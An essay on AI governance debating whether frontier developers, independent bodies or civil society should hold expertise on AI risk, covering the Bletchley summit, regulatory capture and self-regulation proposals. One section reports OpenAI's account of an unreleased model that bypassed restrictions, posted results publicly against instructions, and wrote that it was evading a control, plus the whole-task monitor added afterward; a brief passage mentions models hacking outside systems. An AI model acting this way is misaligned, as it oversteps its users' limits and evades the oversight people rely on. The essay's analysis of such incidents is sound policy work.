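# Who Should Hold Expertise on AI Risk: Frontier AI Companies, Independent Bodies and the Charge of Corporate Entrenchment

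## The dispute and where it began

The British government held the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. By the government's count, about 150 people took part, made up of ministers, industry leaders, academics and some representatives of charities and research institutes. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a joint declaration there. The summit also made public a dispute that continued after it, over who counts as an expert on the dangers of AI. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable AI models. Their staff know things about those models that few outsiders can find out, so governments making policy have an obvious reason to consult them. Critics argue that a government that relies on these companies as its main experts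 lets them help write the rules they will have to obey.

### The statement

Some of the summit's civil society participants made that criticism in a joint statement, *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), dated 1 November, the day before the summit ended. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group, posted it online. The statement's sharpest charge is that presenting a small part of the AI industry as "the primary experts on AI" could concentrate power further in the tech industry, introduce regulation "not fit for purpose", and exclude perspectives that AI needs if it is to work for everyone.

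Any of those claims could be true without the others. The claim about power concerns who gains. The signatories wrote of "further concentrating" power, so in their view expert standing adds to advantages the companies already have. Amba Kak runs the AI Now Institute, a research group that signed the statement. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), delivered to ministers and executives the next day, she listed those advantages as data, computing power, talent and capital.

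The claim about regulation concerns the quality of the rules. Rules built around laboratory tests of new models could work as planned and still miss a welfare office that uses an older system to refuse benefits. Automated benefit decisions are among the harms the signatories named. The signatories also included themselves in their criticism of exclusion, calling their own views those of "a limited few" and asking for more voices from outside the Global North. They were based in the UK and the USA, according to the *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), the copy of the text from the Ada Lovelace Institute, one of the signatories.

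A government could consult widely and still write poor rules. It could also write strict rules that protect the public but entrench the largest companies, because only they can afford to comply. So evidence for one of the three claims does not support the other two.

The signatories also gave governments three priorities for any joint work on AI, including any new institutes that came out of the summit. First, they wanted researchers to study AI in the settings where people use it, and to ask whether it is the right tool for the task. Second, they wanted research that informs policy to be independent of industry, with regulators and researchers setting the terms on which outside evaluators get access to data. Third, they wanted governments to act on known harms now, first by enforcing existing law and then by requiring transparency and testing. They thought a decade of evidence on discrimination,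 privacy lapses and other harms already justified these steps, despite the uncertainty about future models.

The signatories were closer to the host on independence than the tone of their statement suggests. They wrote that companies must not "assign and mark their own homework". Six days earlier, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) that only the organisations developing AI were testing its safety, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". But Sunak did not want to rush to regulate. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, and announced a testing institute inside government. The signatories thought governments already understood enough to legislate.

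The UK government also had a reply to the complaint about narrowness. In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants, it explained that the meeting would concentrate on misuse of advanced models and loss of control over them. It wrote that bias, misinformation and job losses mattered as well, but that other international processes were already dealing with those and a small meeting would make more progress. This is a fair defence of the agenda but a weaker one of the guest list, since a narrow subject does not by itself determine who knows about it.

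No official text from Bletchley used the phrase "primary experts". The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) gave developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, but it also gave companies, civil society and academia a role alongside governments. The roundtable summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) include the view that company safety policies are "just the baseline" and no substitute for regulation. The charge that the summit framed companies as the primary experts therefore has to rest on its agenda, vocabulary and invitations.

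### Who signed

The published list has twelve signatories. Seven are organisations: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, RealML and Responsible AI UK. Five are individuals, who gave their affiliations: Alondra Nelson, Camille Francois, Chinasa T. Okolo, Deborah Raji and Marietje Schaake. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* counted "11 organizations" and reported them as saying that the summit did the world a disservice by looking at future risks. The statement is milder. It calls for regulation of "the full range of risks" and presents action on today's harms as groundwork for dealing with later ones, though Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, did tell the magazine that she worried about distraction.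 More than 100 organisations had sent Sunak a separate open letter two days earlier, announced in Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023).

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a surprising signatory because it is a British think tank that works on extreme risks, the subject the summit was accused of overrating. One of its staff, Jess Whittlestone, was among six lead authors on a July 2023 paper about these risks, alongside people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards, reporting duties and possibly licences for the most dangerous models. An organisation can evidently take catastrophic risk seriously and still object to companies as the leading authorities on it. Accounts that divide the dispute into a "present harms" side and a "future risks" side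 cannot explain why the Centre signed.

Some of the signatories also took part in official work on AI risk. Schaake chaired one of the summit's roundtables, and she and Nelson later became senior advisers to the scientific assessment that the summit launched. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience both reviewed the assessment's current, second edition.

### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them. The British government used roughly this sense at the summit. Anderljung and colleagues had earlier included danger in the definition, describing a frontier model as a highly capable one that could have abilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". The best model of its year might be harmless, in which case it would meet only the first definition.

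The term "frontier AI" is itself contested. Jack Stilgoe, an academic who took part in the summit, complained that the government had let industry set the agenda and that OpenAI had coined the term. Nerlich (2023), in *Frontier AI*, found it in news reports from 2018, several of them Chinese, that didn't associate it with danger, so OpenAI did not coin it. But her chronology supports a weaker version of the complaint. The term took on its association with danger in July 2023, in the paper by Anderljung and colleagues. Later that month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. By September the British government had renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, using a definition close to the one in the July paper. Other critics dislike the frontier metaphor because of its history. Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan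 of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) connects it with land grabs and gold rushes, and Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, called for people to reject the label.

AI safety has no agreed meaning either. British officials admitted this before the summit, and *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) found that researchers still disagreed. The officials defined it broadly, as the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI. If safety concerns only the inner workings and abilities of models, the companies that train them have a strong claim to know most about it. If it also covers what happens when a hospital or an employer uses a model, much of the relevant knowledge lies with nurses, employees and regulators who have never trained one. Four months before Nelson signed the statement, she and the philosopher Seth Lazar made a similar argument in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), which judged the prevailing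 technical agenda inadequate to the critical questions.

Civil society covers organisations that are neither government nor business, such as rights groups, trade unions, charities and campaign groups. Official lists use the term more broadly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which Nelson and Schaake advised on, lists among its "civil society" reviewers the Royal Society, the research organisation RAND and NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry. The number of civil society seats at a meeting may therefore be a poor guide to whether anyone there spoke for the people AI affects.

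An information asymmetry exists when a regulated company knows much more about its product than the regulator does. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model performed in internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. Some of their reasons are legitimate, such as security and intellectual property, but secrecy can also hide bad practice.

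Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), information asymmetry, rapid innovation and the concentration of resources in a few firms make it more likely. Journalists often use the phrase too loosely, for any large corporate influence on policy. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, treat industry participation as an important part of policymaking and reserve "capture" for cases where it puts private welfare above public welfare. The accusation has grown since Bletchley. In June 2026, Birhane, Angius and colleagues made it against both companies and governments in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*. They had searched news coverage of large AI events for known methods of influence and identified 27 patterns, according to the University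 of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. Such coverage can more easily show that companies tried to sway policy than that a rule changed because they did.

### Knowing a risk and deciding about it

People who argue about expertise on AI risk often talk past each other because they are answering different questions: where the expertise is now, where it ought to be, whom governments should hear, and who should decide. Sunak answered three of these separately in his speech. He said that the companies were doing the testing, that the state ought to be able to test for itself, and that only nation states had "the power and legitimacy" to keep their people safe. His officials addressed whom governments should hear when they wrote that frontier safety was "not merely a question for academics and technical experts", but they then kept the event small. It is consistent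 to think that developers know most about their models and that they should have no special say over the law. People wrongly infer that developers should decide because they know most, and just as often that developers have little to teach because they should not decide.

Suppose a company has trained a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software. Attackers could use it to break into computers, and defenders could use it to find and repair the same weaknesses. Anderljung and colleagues thought defenders might even come out ahead, provided they patched faster than attackers could strike. The company's engineers can measure how often the model succeeds, but they are less likely to know how long a small hospital takes to update its machines. Even if everyone pooled what they knew and agreed on the odds, somebody would still have to decide whether better security for firms with good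 technical staff justifies more break-ins at hospitals without them. Knowing the size of the risk doesn't entitle the engineers, or anyone else, to make that decision for other people, and the company that employs them would profit from one of the answers.

The word "safety" can mislead here. *Bletchley declaration*, a commentary on the summit in The Conversation, raises the concern that a safety theme makes regulation look like a set of technical problems for experts in industry and government, when the people affected should also have a say. The declaration itself, according to the article, was broader than feared.

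Three positions follow from this. The first is to rely on the developers, because they have the models, the data and the people, and a regulator who ignores them will make mistakes. This need not mean letting them regulate themselves. Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked for such companies, thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. The second is to resist the framing, because "who are the experts on AI risk?" is a loaded question when companies have helped to define the risk, and to start with the people whom AI harms. The third is to build expertise outside the companies, in public institutes, universities and independent testing organisations, so that governments can check what developers tell them. Many people hold more than one of these positions. The Bletchley signatories resisted the framing and also demanded independent research. Sunak wanted a public institute,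 and boasted in the same speech that the companies had trusted Britain with privileged access to their models.

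## The case for relying on the developers' expertise

People who want governments to rely on the developers usually begin with the practical point that a regulator cannot judge a model it has never seen. Their full argument has four premises.

1. The gravest risks from AI arise in the newest and most capable models.
2. Developers see these models months before anyone else does.
3. Testing them takes scarce staff and very large computing resources, which developers have and governments mostly lack.
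4. Without the knowledge that comes from early sight and testing, governments will write rules that miss the danger or ban the wrong thing.

The weak form of the argument is that governments must consult developers before they regulate, and the strong form is that developers should lead by deciding which dangers matter, how to test for them and when a model is safe enough to release.

The weak conclusion, that governments should ask developers what they have seen, needs only two premises, that developers see the models first and that ignorance of the models leads to bad rules. It would hold even if many grave risks arose elsewhere. It would also hold if a public laboratory could run the tests just as well, because the developer would still have had the model for longer.

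The strong conclusion depends on all four premises, and on nobody else being able to acquire the developers' advantage with better access or a bigger budget. It also depends on two assumptions missing from the list. The first is that whoever knows most about a model also knows most about the harm it can do. The second is that companies will act on what they know, and report it, even when that costs them money.

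### Why the newest models, and why rules go wrong

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, defends the focus on the newest models. He argues that new abilities are most likely to appear in these models first, when society is least ready. A government that monitors them can also see early what many more people, some of them malicious, will soon be able to do. Because only a few companies build these models, the government can keep track of them without a large new bureaucracy.

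The premise has exceptions. Anderljung and colleagues mention a narrow drug-discovery system that was not a frontier model. When researchers asked it for toxic molecules, it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. They leave such systems to more targeted laws, so their case for watching the frontier is about general-purpose models.

Ball gives a good example to support the claim that uninformed rules misfire. Several laws and bills applied only to models above a threshold, often the amount of computing used in training. Developers then found that a further stage of training could make a model much better at reasoning. According to Ball, many of the thresholds would have missed the resulting models, although these were plainly at the frontier. A fixed threshold also covers more and more models as the technology advances, until it reaches small firms that cannot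 afford to comply.

Developers had helped to devise the computing thresholds. The 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, which suggested such a threshold as a first way to identify the models that mattered, had 24 authors, seven of whom gave OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft as an affiliation. The paper also warned that regulators would have to consider data and algorithms. Even so, the example shows how fast knowledge of this technology goes out of date, even among insiders.

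### What developers have that others lack

Developers' most obvious advantage is access to unreleased models. Their staff can work with a new model for weeks or months while everyone else has only its predecessor. They also have the training records, which show what the engineers changed during training and whether the changes helped.

A company that runs a model for the public can keep logs and look for patterns across all its customers, which no single victim or bank can do. Ball imagines criminals using AI agents to defraud 10,000 people in a day. The police would have to deal with each case separately, so he thinks action by the developer would work better. A developer usually can't monitor use this way if it lets people download the model and run it on their own machines.

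Some of the knowledge is tacit. An engineer who has trained several models learns to tell whether a good test score reflects real ability or a flaw in the test, but may find it hard to explain how. Handing over the files does not transfer that skill, so a government that wants it has to hire the people who have it. Ball regards governments' fixed pay scales and slow hiring as obstacles. But he observes that the British and American AI safety institutes had by most accounts recruited able experts who accepted these drawbacks for the sake of public service, so he does not list hiring among the problems specific to government.

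Like pay, a past job at an AI company can keep such people out of government. In 2026 the Trump administration replaced its first choice to head the US government's AI testing centre because he had once worked for Anthropic, as Kahn reported in *A FINRA for AI?* (2026). The next head resigned after about three months.

Computing power matters more for testing as models work for longer. Testing an agent that works for days means running it for days, repeatedly, because the same model may behave differently each time. Developers already have the machines, although they too have to ration them.

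Ball lists seven jobs that he thinks only a developer can take primary responsibility for. Four are technical: checking training data for security flaws, researching how to control models, hardening them against manipulation, and watching for illicit requests. The other three are giving information to the public, models to government testers, and usage data to economists. The list is persuasive about who has to do this work, but it leaves open who should judge whether developers have done it well.

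### A failure that only the company could see

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) is the best recent evidence for the developers' advantage. It describes an unreleased model that could work on a difficult problem for very long periods without supervision. The company's existing pre-release tests had missed the model's faults, which emerged during limited, monitored use inside OpenAI.

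Earlier models had tended to stop when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got around it. In one case it posted its results on a public website, although its user had told it to share them only inside the company. In another it took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but led to something the company would not have approved. OpenAI suspended access, then wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to retain its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that tracks a whole task instead of checking one action at a time. When staff replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity and restored limited access.

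Outsiders knew that the model existed, because OpenAI had announced about two months earlier that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in mathematics. They could even see one of the failures, since the posting was public, and other people working on the same benchmark used the model's method in their own entries. But they could not know that the model had disobeyed an instruction and bypassed a restriction to post. They could not read the reasoning in which, on another occasion, the model had written that it was evading a control, and they could not know that OpenAI had suspended access. A legislator drafting a testing law at the time might reasonably have thought that tests before release were enough.

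This is strong support for consulting developers but weaker support for letting them lead, because OpenAI had every advantage described above and the model still surprised it. Its staff were skilled at testing but found the problem only when they used the model. Outsiders can also learn the main lesson, that a monitor has to follow the whole task, by reading the account. OpenAI wrote that account itself, and it gives examples but no figures on how often the model misbehaved.

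### What developers asked for, and what governments gave them

In 2023 people inside the companies used a version of this argument to ask for regulation. Three of the six people who led the paper by Anderljung and colleagues worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The other 18 authors included academics from Toronto, Harvard and Cambridge, two people from a law firm, and staff of Microsoft and Cohere For AI. None listed an affiliation with a trade union or consumer group. According to a note in the paper, being listed as an author did not mean that a person or their employer endorsed every claim.

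One participant in an online discussion of the paper by Anderljung and colleagues thought its main value was the broad coalition behind it. The participant also thought that loud calls for regulation from industry could backfire, because people would suspect ulterior motives.

The paper gave three reasons for government to step in. Dangerous abilities can appear without the developer expecting or noticing them, safeguards on a widely used model can fail, and models can spread quickly beyond anyone's control. It proposed standards and reporting duties to address these problems. Many parties would help write the standards, and governments would protect whistleblowers. To enforce the rules, governments could let a supervisor punish violations, or require a licence to release, and perhaps even to develop, the most dangerous models.

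Developers would also have to assess risks before release and let outside experts examine their models. All this fits the weak conclusion, because the authors took the insiders' knowledge as a reason to give the state more information. The whistleblower clause suggests they did not expect companies to volunteer everything.

The Frontier Model Forum, which four companies founded that same month, centres on the companies' expertise. Its initial stated goals included safety research, standards and independent evaluations, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). The Forum's current *Our mission* lists three jobs: identifying best practices and supporting standards, advancing the science, and helping governments, academics, civil society and companies share information. The Forum concentrates on chemical,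 biological, radiological, nuclear and serious cyber threats, and works "by drawing on the technical and operational expertise of its member firms". Its members fund it through fees and have representatives on its operating board. It describes itself as a non-profit that does not lobby.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company has to prove that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum's *Membership* lists six companies that qualified: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The rule is sensible for an association of developers, but it would be a poor definition of expertise, because a research group that had studied AI-assisted fraud for ten years could not meet it.

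Governments have given other reasons for relying on the companies, including speed. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) argued that the companies could take steps at once, while regulation was still on its way. Seven companies had made voluntary commitments in July, and eight more followed in September.

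David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, instead said in September 2026 that developers were responsible for making AI safe and that fear of it was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Neither reason depends on developers knowing more than anyone else. Sunak came closer to an argument from expertise in 2023, when he said that only the companies were testing their models, but he treated this as a problem to fix.

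Voluntary measures in the United States have since multiplied. A 2026 executive order created a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models" (The Decoder, *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*). OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules the next day (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). In August the White House and the leading companies agreed on another voluntary framework, but the government kept its text private (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). Smaller developers were unhappy about that.

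On 29 September six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as industry self-regulation that promises controls such as outside evaluators and independent board oversight but refers only vaguely to future laws. The accord is the closest the strong conclusion has come to being policy. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the move towards self-regulation as in many ways a positive step, but added that other questions remained open.

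### Ball's private regulators

Ball also doesn't want a central agency to regulate AI, but he would not leave regulation to the developers. Under his proposal, a legislature creates a commission that licenses private regulators that can show technical competence and independence from industry. A developer may choose to sign up with one of these regulators, which then audits it once a year against published safety and security standards and certifies it if it passes.

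Certification protects a developer from tort claims, which are lawsuits over injury or loss, when a customer misuses its model. A developer that acts recklessly or deceitfully loses this protection. Ball wants several regulators to compete, whereas Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a single industry-funded body in July 2026.

Ball's main objection to a central government regulator is that interest groups can capture it, and one of the two groups he has in mind is the AI companies. When a subject is complicated and the company knows more than the official, the official finds it hard not to defer, even if nobody is corrupt. So on Ball's own account, the privileged knowledge that makes developers worth consulting also lets them steer the regulator.

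The other group is everyone whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, banks, media companies, and the health and education sectors. A central regulator would give them one place to lobby for restrictions, such as a rule that a licensed professional must review AI's work. Ball worries more about this second group because he thinks technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out. He would rather legislatures settle such conflicts publicly.

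He also makes the practical complaints that agencies are slow to adopt new technology and that Congress may underfund them even when both parties support their work. His example is the bureau that enforces US export controls on AI chips, which has bipartisan backing but outdated computer systems and too little funding.

Competition among private regulators might well keep costs down, but developers would have a reason to pick the most lenient one. Ball's severe remedy is that if the commission finds a private regulator negligent and revokes its licence, every developer with that regulator loses its legal protection, including those that behaved well. This gives careful companies a reason to avoid lax regulators.

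This power would probably deter only gross failure, because few commissions would strip several of the country's largest companies of protection over moderate laxity. Ball calls it a blunt instrument. The commission would also have to know enough about the models to recognise laxity, so it would face the information asymmetry too. Ball expects a specialised private body to know more about the companies than a government agency would, which is plausible but untested. He concedes that some of the body's staff would have to come from the industry and might still have money in it, and he suggests making them sell their holdings or limiting their number.

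The proposal is also narrower than "governance" implies, covering only physical injury and loss of property. It would not cover the welfare office that wrongly refuses benefits unless legislators added discrimination to the scheme and, in exchange, shielded developers from civil rights claims.

### From the model to the harm

Developers who know how well a model breaks into software may still not know how slowly hospitals patch theirs, and usage logs only partly supply that kind of knowledge. In a case of fraud, developers can see from the logs that somebody is producing convincing messages in bulk, but not what happens after the messages are sent. Banks know which customers pay, which warnings make them hesitate and how often the money is recovered, and anyone writing a rule about fraud needs those facts at least as much as the logs.

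How much the developers' privileged knowledge matters depends on the risk. When a model gets round its developer's limits, as OpenAI's did, the model's behaviour is most of the problem, and the developer has most of the relevant knowledge. With biological weapons, the developer can record what the model produces, but it takes a biologist to judge whether the instructions would work. Ball's list of developers' duties includes giving models to the government for national security testing, which makes most sense if officials know things about those risks that the companies don't. With job losses or unfair benefit decisions, the model may be only a small part of the problem. The argument from privileged knowledge is therefore good for loss of control, fair for weapons and cyberattacks, and poor for most of the harms that the Bletchley signatories named.

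### Whether companies will report bad news

A developer that finds a serious fault has reasons to keep quiet, since disclosure can delay a product, frighten investors and invite regulation. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the White House accord that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, the company had the knowledge, as the argument predicts, but did not act on it in time. The report is also a problem for the weak conclusion, because a government that consults a developer usually hears from executives, who may not pass on what their engineers have told them.

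Sacks defends the developers by arguing that the threat of lawsuits and market pressure already discipline them. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished, but to stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability, as Constantin reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). European law also extends liability on 9 December 2026, when it begins to treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, meaning that the maker can be liable however careful it was.

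Ball thinks lawsuits are a bad way to govern the development of these models. Judges and juries without technical knowledge would write the first standards, plaintiffs would sue the richest company whether or not it was most to blame, and by most estimates only about half the money awarded reaches victims. He compares AI to the telephone and notes that nobody can sue the phone company because a fraudster made a call. His scheme would therefore remove part of the discipline that Sacks counts on. But he agrees with Sacks about a company's own use of its models, and would leave the developer liable if a model escaped during internal work and harmed outsiders.

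Liability is also an unreliable way to get companies to disclose dangers. It gives them good reason to prevent harm, but it also discourages them from writing down the dangers they know about, because those records would be useful evidence in a later lawsuit.

The next reply is that developers have reputations to protect. Ball expects them to do so because they want to sell to large firms in regulated industries, and he thinks losing a certificate could hurt them more than a fine. This is persuasive up to a point, but customers can only punish what they find out about, so reputation works best when somebody outside the company checks. Ball's scheme adds those outside checks, which market pressure alone doesn't provide.

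Many people in these companies also care about safety. The warnings that OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed came from inside the company, and Basu calls Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development. Concerned staff make it more likely that a company will notice a danger. Whether anyone outside hears about it depends on the staff's bosses, or on the sort of whistleblower protection that Anderljung and colleagues asked for.

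The most convincing reply is that companies do sometimes publish facts that embarrass them. In a leaked share prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. OpenAI's July account is better evidence, because it was specific and unflattering and described what other developers should look for. Still, OpenAI published it after fixing the problems and restoring access, and concluded that the episode supported its existing practice of releasing models in stages. Outsiders also have no way to estimate how many failures companies keep private.

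## The charge that this entrenches corporate power

Many critics would object to relying on the developers even if every developer reported its failures honestly, because their concern is the companies' power. A company treated as an authority on AI risk can influence which dangers officials worry about, what evidence they accept and what the rules require. It usually also has far more money and computing power than anyone else in the debate.

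Two groups make this charge. Public-interest critics, who mostly work at research institutes and rights groups, think companies use talk of safety to delay binding law. Open-research critics, among them computer scientists and people who worry about competition, think safety rules will shut everyone but those companies out of the technology. Both groups believe a few companies control too much of AI, but they want very different responses from governments.

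### How naming a risk becomes power

In the best-known cases of regulatory capture, officials take favours. The Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026) describes the US agency that oversaw offshore drilling when the Deepwater Horizon platform exploded in 2010. Federal investigators found that oil companies had given the agency gifts and meals, and sometimes paid it illegally.

Public-interest critics describe a mechanism that would work even if every official and executive were honest. Companies name the risks, and those risks require technical tests that only companies can run. Governments therefore settle for voluntary oversight, and harms that the tests cannot detect drop off the agenda.

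The term "narrative power" comes from Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories*, an essay from January 2025. It means using stories, framing and personal standing to make one way of talking about a subject seem natural and to steer research. The essay's best example is a US Senate hearing in May 2023, where Senator John Kennedy asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to "tell us what rules to implement". Part of the explanation is that many governments have outsourced their technology since the 1980s, and so lost staff who might have answered Kennedy's question.

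Consulting professors instead of executives may reduce corporate influence less than it seems. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, argued in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI* that large firms had influenced AI research for over a decade, including which work earns prestige at top conferences and which counts as cutting-edge. If she is right, academic advisers can share the industry's view of what matters without having worked in it.

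Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that tracks automated decisions, made a similar point about journalists. In *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, written just after the Bletchley summit, he argued that attention brings power and that catastrophes make good stories. He wrote that even hostile reporters tended to repeat the idea of an unstoppable technology instead of asking what was missing.

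Marsh compared the €113 million that technology companies spent on lobbying the EU in one year with the roughly €2 million a year that one of the main charitable funds in the field spends on advocacy. This exaggerates the gap, because it compares a whole industry's lobbying with a single fund's spending, but the real gap is probably still very wide.

Gina Helfrich argues that the label "frontier AI" is itself harmful. A frontier is a place few people have reached, so the word suggests that whoever has gone furthest knows the dangers best. The label also leaves out older systems, such as a ten-year-old program that scores benefit claims. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) makes a related complaint that the term "AI" covers both a chatbot that talks to children and an algorithm that sets prices, although the two need different rules.

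Companies choose their words for effect, but so do others. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a guide for people worried about extreme risks, advises them to pick terms without unnecessarily negative connotations for their audience.

Kak's remarks at Bletchley help explain why the risks that companies name tend to need tests that only companies can run. Kak observed that people at the summit assumed larger scale meant more capability, and that the push for scale increases demand for chips, cloud services and data that very few firms control. If danger also grows with scale, then the people best placed to study it are those who can afford to work at that scale. She wanted evaluators to examine AI where people use it, and asked "safety for whom?" A laboratory test may show whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen, but it will not show that an elderly patient has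 lost health cover because of an automated decision.

Sunak had just announced that leading companies would let governments test models before release. Kak welcomed this but thought the agreement would stay fragile until legislators wrote it into law. She asked why a company would change a product on an evaluator's advice if the change reduced its profits, and whether evaluators had the money, access and legal protection to be independent.

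### Tests that are rigorous and immature at once

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the last step, from testing to voluntary oversight. It borrows a framework that the legal scholar Tim Wu devised in 2003 for file-sharing networks. Wu observed that programmers can write code to reduce the burden of a law, either by avoiding the law or by getting it changed. He thought of changing the law mainly as lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that AI companies' safety work can have the same effect, because lawmakers can cite it instead of adopting a binding rule.

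Their main example is the testing of models for dangerous abilities. Companies have promised to add safeguards when a model reaches a set level of ability, and they describe the tests that detect this as rigorous. Anthropic wrote of "strong evidence", and OpenAI wrote of "science-backed" evaluations. Yet when lawmakers have proposed binding rules, the same companies have described the science as "nascent". In a 2024 letter about a Californian bill, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave this as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early".

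So the tests are good enough for the companies' own promises but too immature to write into law. The natural policy is then to fund more research on testing, which makes the promises look more scientific. Yew and Judge add that some of the research money comes from the companies, and that the British government's testing institute often does not publish its results or reveal whether a company acted on them. They compare this to the credit rating agencies, which were paid by the banks whose bonds they rated.

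The companies' two claims are compatible, however, because a test can be good enough to tell a firm when to add a safeguard and still be too crude to write into law for ten years. Yew and Judge describe an effect that safety techniques can have, without arguing that the techniques fail or that the people who promote them are insincere. Their claim is harder to refute than a charge of bad faith, but also harder to measure. They document that companies made the argument, but not how many legislators it persuaded. However, 15 of the 17 experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named agenda-setting as a way industry influences AI policy.

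California's SB 1047, a useful test of this whole account, would have imposed documentation and review duties on the largest AI companies for a narrow class of advanced models. According to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, much of the industry fought the bill. OpenAI's Altman had told Congress that regulation was essential, but about fifteen months later his company lobbied against it. Anthropic first opposed the bill, then decided that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The governor vetoed it. The industry's opposition is what one would expect if companies liked safety measures only as long as they were voluntary.

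### Did extreme risk crowd out other harms?

The claim that other harms are neglected has weaker support. The AI Now Institute says that worries about extinction have often drawn attention away from the harms AI already does, but it also points out that Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, called for action on both in a speech the day the summit opened. Her speech is evidence that the critics had a powerful ally at the time. Marsh himself praised the European Union's AI Act, then in its final negotiations, for sorting systems by use and setting standards for welfare and transport. European legislators were evidently still able to attend to these harms while the British discussed catastrophe.

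Seth Lazar, the philosopher who questioned the technical safety agenda with Alondra Nelson, has also defended ethical work on future AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, he answers the objection that such work feeds hype and distracts from the present. He would limit it to futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they now know about AI and society. This limit excludes much speculation about superintelligence but allows questions about how next year's models might affect a bank or an election.

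The AI Now Institute itself recounts that extreme risk was at the centre of government attention in 2023. By 2025, it says, the dominant argument in Washington was that regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China, and the institute thought holding AI companies to account had become harder than ever. If the companies' influence came from talk of catastrophe, they should have lost some of it when governments stopped listening to that talk. Their influence seems more likely to come from money, computing power and scarce staff, and they can probably use it to promote whichever argument suits them at the time. That is still narrative power, but discrediting the fear of catastrophe would not reduce it.

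### Fear of a permissioned frontier

Open-research critics start from the same concentration of resources but worry about what happens if governments pass safety laws. In July 2023 Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, replied to proposals that Anderljung and colleagues had published that month. Howard argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, because nobody can make one that cannot be used for harm. He concluded that a regulator who wants guaranteed safety must keep the full model from the public and let people use it only through a restricted service such as ChatGPT.

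People inside the company can still study the full model, retrain it and use it to build the next one, so their lead over everyone else grows. Outsiders who want that power will try to steal the model or get jobs that give them access to it. Howard thinks licensing makes things worse, because a newcomer would need permission to build anything as good as the best existing models. Whoever granted that permission would be an obvious target for regulatory capture.

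Howard can accept that AI is dangerous, because the more powerful the technology turns out to be, the worse it is for a few companies to have sole use of it. This makes his argument more interesting than the common complaint that safety fears are hype.

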